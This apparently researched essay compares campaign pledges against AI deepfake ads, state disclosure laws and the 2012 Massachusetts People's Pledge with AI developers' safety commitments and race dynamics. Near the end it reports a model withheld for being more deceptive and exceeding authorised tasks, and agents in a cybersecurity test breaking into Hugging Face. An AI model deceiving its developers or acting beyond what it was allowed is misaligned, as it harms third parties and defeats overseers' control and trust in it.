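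Total spending doesn't explain much of the gap either. Republicans outspent Democrats, so they would have run more AI ads even if both parties had been equally willing to use them. In the two weeks to 11 October, pro-Republican spending in Senate races was $267 million and pro-Democratic spending was $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Republicans accounted for 58% of that total, compared with 88% of the spending on AI ads.

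Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, gave Rogelberg a different explanation. He said campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react to a new tactic, and Republican voters are more relaxed about AI because their leaders have promoted it. This explanation has some merit, but more Republicans still view AI negatively than positively. In polling cited by FiftyPlusOne, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% mostly bad.

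Few voters accept fakes when pollsters ask about them specifically. In a survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even if Republicans made up 40% of respondents and all of the other 5% were Republicans, seven in eight Republicans would still have objected.

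People don't always change their vote over things they call unacceptable, though. In the surveys by Jungherr and his colleagues, the party behind a deceptive fake lost no significant support. A Republican campaign could reasonably have expected its voters to disapprove of a fake in a poll and still vote for its candidate.

Party leaders probably matter more than voters' attitudes. A study by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected a bad reaction from the press and public. Trump's administration then began to post AI images routinely, which Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at CDT, told Tuquero was "a really normalizing force". In June the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, posted what looked like a female version of Talarico, and a check with Google's AI tool Gemini found that Google AI had made or edited most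 or all of the image.

Many Democrats were campaigning against data centres and the power of technology companies, and using AI-generated ads would have undercut that message. Seventy per cent of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed having a data centre built nearby. The Democrats' restraint suited a party out of power in a year when AI was unpopular, and it could disappear if AI becomes more popular or if Democrats come to believe that fakes are losing them seats.

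### What state laws changed

Schumer had wanted government rules, and by 2026 many states had them. Sixteen states had enacted AI legislation by the end of the 2024 campaign, according to *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024). By October 2026, Greenwood counted 30 states that required some kind of disclaimer on political ads with AI content. Only 27% of the ads in the Wesleyan count carried a disclaimer.

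The 27% figure does not measure compliance, because it includes ads in states without a law, such as Kansas and Missouri. If AI ads were spread evenly over the 50 states, which is a crude assumption, about 60% of them would have run where a law applied. Even if every disclaimer in the count appeared in those states, only 45% of the ads there (27 out of 60) would have had one. Many statutes also cover only deceptive content or only the weeks before a vote, so some of the unlabelled ads were legal.

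In a clearer example from New York, Blakeman's campaign against Governor Kathy Hochul released a 43-second video in which AI versions of Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. State law requires political communications to disclose AI. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the video included a notice of who paid for it but no mention of AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. In late September, less than six weeks before the vote, the violation was still only an allegation.

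Texas has a much harsher penalty, but its law covers only the 30 days before an election. Publishing a political deepfake in that period is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. For the midterms, the period began on 4 October, seven months after the NRSC's ad came out and four months after the Citizens for Sanity ads. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that "a lot of the damage" would already have happened by the time the ban took effect. The offence also requires an intent to deceive, so a sponsor who adds a notice, even a late one, has some basis for a defence.

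But the NRSC and Paxton's campaign included notices, even though the Texas deepfake law is a ban, not a labelling rule. They may have wanted that defence, been following the platforms' rules for political ads, or thought the notice did no harm. Two ads with a notice in Texas and one without in New York are too few to show much about the laws' effect, but they aren't evidence of a strong one.

A legislature that tries to close these holes may lose in court. California banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election and allowed anyone who received it to sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. The law exempted satire only if it carried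 a label in very large type, and Mendez noted that the label on a video like Kohls's would have filled the screen. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

The American experience therefore gives little support to the claim that rules work where pledges fail. In principle, a law improves on a pledge because it binds outside groups and both sides, so nobody has to give up fakes alone. But a campaign deciding whether to add a disclaimer will also consider the chance of a penalty before the election, and in 2026 that chance was close to zero. Even a large fine may not deter a candidate if it comes months after they have won. In the notation of the worked example, the laws raised L but barely changed p.

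Pledges have one advantage over laws, because parties can promise to avoid speech that the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning. The DNC's draft ruled out misleading AI content, "Period." Courts would probably strike down a statute with the same wording, but the Democratic committees could have signed the draft immediately.

Axios reported before the election that Democrats wanted a federal disclosure requirement if they won back Congress. The requirement would cover states like Kansas and Missouri, but it would not help much in a case like Blakeman's unless someone could also rule on a complaint within days.

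### Whether the ads worked

Talarico won, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, lost up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026) concluded that the ads "didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere."

The results alone can't establish that. In a year that bad for the party, Republicans would probably have lost many seats whatever their ads looked like. The Bible ad could have moved the margin in Texas by a point in Paxton's favour without winning him the race. It could also have backfired, as Democrats had bet it would, and widened his loss. To find out, researchers would have to compare voters who saw an ad with similar voters who didn't, ideally by deciding at random who saw it.

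The polling suggests that fakes could provoke some backlash even when they carry disclaimers. About nine in ten likely voters in the consultants' survey called a fake of an opponent "completely unacceptable" whether or not the video disclosed its use of AI, Shuham reported. If voters act on that view, a sponsor gets no credit for adding a notice, but if they don't, it has little reason to stop making fakes.

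Ridout was more concerned about harm that doesn't show up in any one race. He told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its false claim, and that others may decide to believe nothing. This harm is the shared −1 from the worked example, and it affected Democrats too, although they made few of the ads.

Whether campaigns think the ads can work may matter more for the next election than whether they did. The Republican strategists who spoke to Javaid after the defeat said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try, and they did not talk about giving up the ads.

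## The Massachusetts Senate pledge of 2012 and its penalty

Outside groups can still air deepfakes when a candidate promises not to use them, as several did in 2026. In 2012, Scott Brown, the Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, found a partial answer to a similar problem. They wanted outside groups to stop advertising in their race but had no power to order it. Legislators had little power either after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which freed corporations to spend independently on elections. Brown and Warren therefore agreed to fine themselves if outside groups advertised.

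Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren signed the People's Pledge in January 2012. If an outside group ran ads in the race, the candidate who benefited would pay half the cost of the ads to a charity that the other candidate chose.

### How the penalty worked

If an environmental group had spent $1 million on television ads attacking Brown, Warren's campaign would have had to give $500,000 to a charity of Brown's choice within three days of learning what the ads cost, how long they would run and who had paid for them. The group, which hadn't signed the pledge, would have owed nothing. Warren's campaign would have owed the same amount if the ads had praised her instead. Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012) reproduces the agreement, which covered television, radio and online ads by anyone other than the two campaigns, even the candidates'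 own parties.

Any outside advertiser could therefore trigger a payment. The candidates wrote jointly to active groups to warn them that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help". They also asked television and radio stations to reject outside ads.

In theory, the fine was too small to keep outside groups from advertising. Sitaraman (2014), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, describes a candidate with $2 million for ads whose outside supporters spend another $1 million. After the candidate pays the $500,000 penalty, there is still $2.5 million of advertising in the candidate's favor. Sitaraman, who was Warren's policy director during the campaign, argues that outside dollars are worth less than campaign dollars because the law restricts groups from coordinating with the campaign and they don't know its plans. But the fine alone would deter a group only if its dollar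 did less good than 50 cents spent by the candidate.

Groups also had to consider bad press for their candidate and the other side's likely response. The League of Conservation Voters had spent about $2 million attacking Brown before the pledge. *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds* (Bierman, 2012) reports that the League's senior vice president, Navin Nayak, said the group had "no intentions of breaking the pledge" but that the floodgates might open on the other side. The groups were acting as if they had made their own pledge, conditional on the other side's restraint.

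Breaches on television were easy to spot, so p, in the worked example's notation, was close to 1. Stations keep public logs of who bought airtime and for how much, their sales representatives tell campaigns about rivals' purchases, and many groups announce their ads in press releases. Online ads were harder to spot because they reached narrower audiences.

Nobody had the job of judging disputes. A lawsuit would probably have outlasted the election, so the candidates relied on the press and kept the text to a page and a half so that reporters could read it without a lawyer. A candidate who refused to pay would have faced stories about breaking a promise made only a few months earlier.

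An earlier Massachusetts pact had no penalty. In 1996 the Senate candidates John Kerry and William Weld agreed to cap their spending at $6.9 million each. The agreement collapsed weeks before the vote, with each candidate accusing the other of exceeding the limit.

### The two payments

Brown made the first of his two penalty payments in the spring of 2012 after a small political action committee ran online ads supporting him, apparently without knowing about the pledge. He owed about $337, according to CBS News' *Brown Agrees To Donate $1K To Autism Over PAC Ad* (2012), but sent $1,000 to the Autism Consortium, the charity Warren had picked.

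The second payment involved a dispute over whether the pledge covered issue ads. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, ran radio ads that asked voters to tell Brown to oppose higher taxes on oil companies. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover such ads, and ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012) agreed that it didn't do so explicitly. But in January Brown had signed a letter to outside groups stating that the pledge included "any issue advocacy advertisements". Within days he agreed to pay, and he presented the payment as closing a loophole. Bierman gives the amount of the cheque as $34,545, and ABC gives it as $35,545.

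Warren never had to pay. Brown paid twice, for a total of about 0.05% of the $77 million the two campaigns spent, and he got good publicity in return, some of it from his own radio ad taking credit for the pledge. Neither candidate ever owed enough to make refusing to pay attractive.

Giving up outside advertising was the more important sacrifice, though Brown was at first glad to make it. Before the pledge, groups had spent about $3 million on ads against him and more than $1.6 million on ads against Warren. "He was getting buried by these negative ads," an aide told Roll Call (*Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From People's Pledge*, 2012). Warren benefited too. Her unsubstantiated claims of Cherokee heritage dominated the news for more than a month that spring, but by August nobody had made an ad about them.

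By October the pledge was probably hurting Brown. He trailed by two to six points, according to The Washington Times (2012), and Warren had raised $7 million more than he had, as Dooling reported for PR Watch. Sitaraman expects a losing candidate to be the most tempted to break such a pledge. Groups founded by the Republican strategist Karl Rove had plenty of money and had never promised to stay out of the race, yet they ran no television ads, and Brown kept the agreement until he lost. This comes close to an example of a candidate keeping a pledge that hurt him, although the harm may have been modest by then, because the candidates' own ads already filled so much airtime that a late outside campaign would have been expensive and easy to miss.

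### What happened to outside spending

Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, compared the race with three other competitive 2012 Senate races. The figures come from Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* and from Sitaraman's account of the full study.

| | Massachusetts | Virginia, Ohio and Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups' share of spending | 9% | 62%, 47% and 64% |
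| Spending by outside groups | $8 million | $135 million in total |
| Money from undisclosed donors | $3.3 million | $19.8 million, $14.1 million and $13.6 million |
| Share of television ads that were negative | 36% | 84% on average |

In dollars, outside groups spent less than a fifth as much in Massachusetts as they averaged in the other three states, so the candidates' own record spending only partly explains the groups' low share there.

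Still, this is one race, and its candidates chose to sign the pledge. Political analysts told Bierman that few other races had candidates so evenly matched and so well financed. Candidates who can buy plenty of airtime themselves have the least to lose by signing, and outside groups may have less to add to their races anyway. When Common Cause published the study, it was also urging the next pair of Massachusetts candidates to sign.

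The figure for negative ads partly follows from the figure for outside spending. In the other three states, 97% of outside groups' ads were negative, so removing those ads would lower the overall share of negative ads even if the candidates attacked each other as much as before.

The evidence from within Massachusetts is better. According to *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending* (Miller, 2013), outside groups spent more than $4.6 million on ads before the pledge and nothing on television ads afterwards. A food workers' union had bought nearly $15,000 of online ads for Warren when it learned of the pledge, and it reworked them to support President Obama instead. A bankers' super PAC that was considering ads against Warren stayed out after she wrote to it.

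### Where the money went instead

The pledge did not cover mail, phone calls or canvassing. The Washington Times reported in late October that outside groups had spent more than $2.3 million on these in about two months. Two conservative groups spent $718,397 on mailers against Warren. The League of Conservation Voters spent nearly $1 million on calls, mail and what its vice president described as "a massive door-to-door operation". A firefighters' union wrapped a motor coach in a pro-Warren message and drove it around Springfield, where the candidates were debating.

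Rove's group Crossroads GPS paid for robocalls that repeated claims fact-checkers had already rejected about Warren and Obama's health care law. The Boston Globe's editorial board thought the calls violated the spirit of the pledge, but Warren's campaign did not ask Brown to pay. Instead, the state parties filed complaints with the Federal Election Commission. According to WBUR's *Mass. Dems, GOP File Competing FEC Complaints* (2012), Democrats accused Brown of illegally coordinating the calls with Rove's group, and Republicans accused Warren of illegally coordinating mailings with a union.

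The groups' total spending remained far below that in the other three states, so they redirected only part of what they might have spent on ads. But an AI pledge that also covered only ads would have missed the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire.

### Who refused to sign again

Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counted 18 races in which candidates proposed the pledge in 2014, up from two in 2012. Few opponents accepted. *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob, 2015), a critique written for a group that opposes limits on political spending, found that Brown and Warren were still the only pair of general election candidates for Congress who had both agreed to one.

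Brown himself refused Jeanne Shaheen's offer of a pledge in 2014, when he ran against her for the Senate in New Hampshire. He called the offer "self-serving and hypocritical" (Plourde, 2014, in *The Sidebar*). He told reporters that the "horse has kinda left the barn", because outside groups had already spent nearly $2 million on the race. HuffPost pointed out that such groups had also spent heavily in Massachusetts before he signed the pledge there.

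Other candidates cited principle or accused the proposer of hypocrisy. In the 2013 special election in Massachusetts, the Republican Gabriel Gomez turned down Ed Markey's proposal, saying that the only pledge he would take was his naval officer's oath to the Constitution. Outside money then paid for a blitz of negative ads, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) reported that in Alaska the Republican Dan Sullivan proposed a pledge to Senator Mark Begich, whose campaign called Sullivan a hypocrite for supporting the *Citizens United* decision.

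I suspect most candidates refused for the simpler reason that the pledge rarely hurts both sides equally. A candidate who expects more outside help than the opponent has no reason to give it up. Sitaraman thinks Brown and Warren could agree because each feared getting less outside help than the other. Liberal groups were already attacking Brown, while Warren, a critic of Wall Street, expected its money to go to him.

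He also argues that such pledges are best suited to fiercely contested races, because both candidates can usually afford their own ads and both fear outside attacks. In the worked example, a tied race makes breaking a pledge most tempting. These points can both be true, because a close race makes it more valuable both to attack the rival and to avoid being attacked. Rivals may therefore be more willing to sign a pledge but find it harder to keep.

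Pledges in party primaries had mixed results. Markey and Stephen Lynch signed one for the 2013 Democratic Senate primary that also covered direct mail. Outside groups still spent roughly $2 million, nearly 90% of it benefiting Markey, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Much of the money went to voter mobilisation, which the pledge allowed, but the billionaire Tom Steyer also paid for ads after Markey had tried to dissuade him (Sunlight Foundation's *People's splurge* (2013)). Steyer was campaigning against an oil pipeline, and a donor with his own cause may care less about a fine on the candidate. Markey's campaign said it would accept the consequences.

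In Rhode Island, three Democrats running for governor in 2014 signed a similar pledge. The only known breach was a $1,200 newspaper ad, and both candidates who benefited agreed to pay, according to *Rolling Back the Tide* (Crowther, 2014). A union also spent $100,000 on a YouTube video, but nobody owed anything for it because the union had not paid to distribute it.

### What an AI version would need

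The simplest version of the pledge would not mention AI. If James Talarico and Ken Paxton had signed the 2012 text for their Texas race, outside groups' fakes of Talarico would have cost Paxton money, and nobody would have had to establish how the fakes were made. But Paxton relied so heavily on outside groups' ads that signing would have put him at a serious disadvantage. The 2012 text also set no penalty for a candidate's own ads, so it would not have covered the ad in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Bible.

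Campaigns would give up less by signing a narrower pledge that covered only fakes, but it would be much harder to enforce. To enforce the 2012 pledge, a campaign had to know that an ad had run, what it cost and whom it helped. Under the narrower pledge, it would also have to show that the ad was fake, and detectors can't reliably do that, as Bloomberg found with the Biden robocall.

A more practical test would make the advertiser prove that the footage is real. If an ad appears to show a candidate saying or doing something, the candidate could demand the original recording, and the ad would count as a fake if the sponsor didn't produce one within, say, three days. Reporters could follow this without any software. It would also make it harder for a candidate to dismiss a genuine recording as AI. The signatories would still have to decide beforehand how to treat obvious satire and ads like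 the one in which an AI Talarico reads out things he really wrote.

The cost could again be a share of what the sponsor pays to show the ad. For the average AI ad without a disclaimer in September 2026, a 50% penalty would come to about $275,000. But the rate has to rise if some fakes escape. Let v be what an outside dollar is worth to the candidate, measured in campaign dollars, and r the penalty rate. If p is again the chance of being caught, the fine alone deters the ad only when

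p × r ≥ v

If v is 0.8 and every fake is caught, the penalty rate must be 80%. If half are caught, it must be 160%. If only one in seven is caught, as Indicator's audit found on Instagram, it must be 560%.

Rates that high encourage sabotage. Brown and Warren worried about "sham ads", which pretend to help a candidate in order to hurt them. Wachob gives an example from Arizona in 2008, when a gay rights group sent an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate. The email angered that candidate's own voters and, under the state's public funding rules, brought the opponent extra money. Under an AI pledge, a saboteur could air a crude fake of one candidate and make sure everybody recognised it as a fake, so that the other candidate had to pay. At a 50% rate, the saboteur spends $2 for every $1 the victim pays. At 560%, the victim pays $5.60 for every $1 the saboteur spends. When detection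 is poor, candidates must therefore choose between a fine too small to deter fakes meant to help them and one large enough for an enemy to exploit.

To cover outside groups, the pledge could make the candidate who benefits from an attack pay, as in 2012. This is straightforward with two candidates but not in a primary, where an attack on one may help several others. Five Democrats in a 2013 Massachusetts House primary agreed that if a group had endorsed one of them, that candidate would pay a penalty for its attacks on the rest. If the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates it hadn't attacked faced little penalty and only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours.

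Anonymous fakes are the hardest for such a pledge to cover. Under the 2012 pledge, the three days for payment began only once a campaign knew an ad's cost, duration and source, which it might never learn for an anonymous fake. If the fake spreads through unpaid posts, there is no ad buy, so a penalty of half the ad's cost would be zero. A flat fine would not solve this, because anyone could then trigger it against a candidate they disliked by posting a fake. A pledge of this kind could work for television ads, where station logs record the buyer and the price, but it would have done nothing about the Connolly deepfake in Ireland.

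## Safety promises among the leading AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all signed the 2024 tech accord, have also promised to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, and some have promised to delay or withhold a model that isn't safe enough. Keeping such a promise can set a developer back months while its rivals carry on. Outsiders also have no equivalent of a television station's public log where they could check whether a company skipped a test.

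### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

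A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins, but when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

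Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

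se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it stays behind only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. A team with a narrow lead can therefore take hardly any precautions before the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Similarly, a candidate in a tied race has the most to gain from a fake.

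Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

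In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Adding teams doesn't increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Information about rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. To know whether a pledge is holding, however, rivals need information about each other's precautions, not their capabilities. An auditor could in principle confirm that a developer ran its safety tests without revealing how far ahead it is.

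The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that teams race only once, that precautions always slow them down, and that there are no customers who might prefer a safer product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.

In this model, teams that expected a terrible disaster would take full precautions, because enmity shrinks towards zero as the disaster gets worse. On the model's scale, enmity is (W − L)/(W + D), where W is the value of winning, L is the value of coming second, and D is the harm from a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which the winner gains a large advantage, everyone shares the catastrophe, and players race however large the catastrophe is. If that is right, convincing developers of the danger will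 not slow them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about AI's risks more loudly than almost any of his competitors, and his company is still among the leaders of the race.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model.

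Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator only if the company itself had published enough evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

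| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The scores averaged 53%. Like the Brennan Center's ratings of the tech accord, they measure disclosure, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

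All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Three companies earned two of the three points and two others must have earned one each, which makes 8 points out of 48.) The low scores may reflect neglect, since securing weights costs money and brings in no customers, but a company with excellent security also has good reason not to describe it.

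The companies racing hardest scored highest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This seems to contradict the race model, but no indicator measured whether a company had delayed a release or given up a lead, so a developer could score well without slowing down.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing, which is the selection problem again. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

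At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI went further, promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Publishing a framework was easy for some of them. Anthropic had done so in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Holding back a model would be much harder, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

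### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

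Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

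Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had also come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Some of the safeguards for the highest levels might have been impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

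Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always have complied, but it said it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's intent. Openly withdrawing a promise does serve the public better than quietly making it meaningless.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said its models did not yet require this. The company had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May, according to its website.

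The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Strictly speaking, Anthropic revised a promise, and it had always said it would update the policy regularly. But rivals and the public can't rely much on a promise that a developer can withdraw shortly before it becomes hard to keep. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control. That promise made no exception for what rivals were doing.

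Anthropic kept the affordable part of the policy. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". Pausing would have been much more expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anything had triggered it. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones continued, had "not yet arisen".

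The race model as it stands doesn't support Anthropic's argument. With five teams, maximum enmity, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60%. It falls to 50% if one team drops out, because the remaining four have less reason to skimp on precautions. But the model assumes that all teams are equally willing to take precautions, while Anthropic's argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers that would replace it. That may be true, but every developer can say the same about itself, and none will pause if they all believe it.

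### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy also includes what Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent commitments". Anthropic will follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a conditional pledge, in the terms used for political parties' promises.

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Under the revised version, it applies its safeguards by default but may relax them if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

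If every developer had OpenAI's clause, all would start with safeguards in place, but one careless release could give the others an excuse to loosen theirs. Under Anthropic's clause, none would start with the stricter safeguards because each would wait for evidence that the others had adopted them. OpenAI's version is therefore better at preserving existing safeguards. Anthropic's is less likely to fail after a single breach, but it needs one developer to adopt the stricter safeguards before the others do.

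Both clauses also depend on knowing what rivals do. A developer can test whether a competitor's released model answers dangerous questions, but it can't easily see how well the competitor guards its weights or monitors the models it uses internally.

Retaliation is also more harmful here than in the repeated game between two campaigns. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, and OpenAI responds by removing its own protections. The rival loses some of its advantage, but anyone who wants a weapon now has two models that can help. If the rival's model is just as capable and freely available, OpenAI's adds little danger, which is presumably what OpenAI's last condition is meant to establish. OpenAI would judge this itself, while it had a commercial interest in the answer.

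### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

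The next day, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, and that this sometimes meant not training a model at all. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the interview took place on the day AI executives met President Trump at the White House.

This is better evidence of restraint than anything in the White House scores. Because of its own test results, OpenAI withheld a model that was nearly ready to sell, even though its rivals had not promised to wait. Unlike Sora in 2024, the model was part of the company's main product line.

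The sacrifice was limited. OpenAI went only a matter of weeks without a new flagship before releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had self-interested reasons to be careful. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company was facing a class action over the incident. Another misbehaving model could have hurt the company more than the delay did, and few businesses want to pay for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

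OpenAI had earlier been less patient. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that company emails seen by The New York Times showed executives calling for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. The two episodes suggest that the company grew more cautious after a damaging public failure, as ElevenLabs had after the Biden robocall.

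### The joint commitment of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, though much of the coverage carries the next day's date. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give the staff responsible for these controls enough power. They also promised to work with an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. None of these is a promise to delay or withhold a model. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

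Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. A company that writes its own promise is unlikely to include anything it would find hard to keep. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was only a start, and according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

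The original accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

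These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the 2024 tech accord's commitments, because a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year's Eve or not. The later stages are weaker, since the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to White House wording reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and still release several new models before an auditor finished a report.

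### Why rivals can't simply agree

A developer that fears losing ground by pausing alone could agree with its rivals to pause together, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. Antitrust law lets a company hold back its own product, but it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A joint promise to train no larger model for six months could closely resemble such an agreement.

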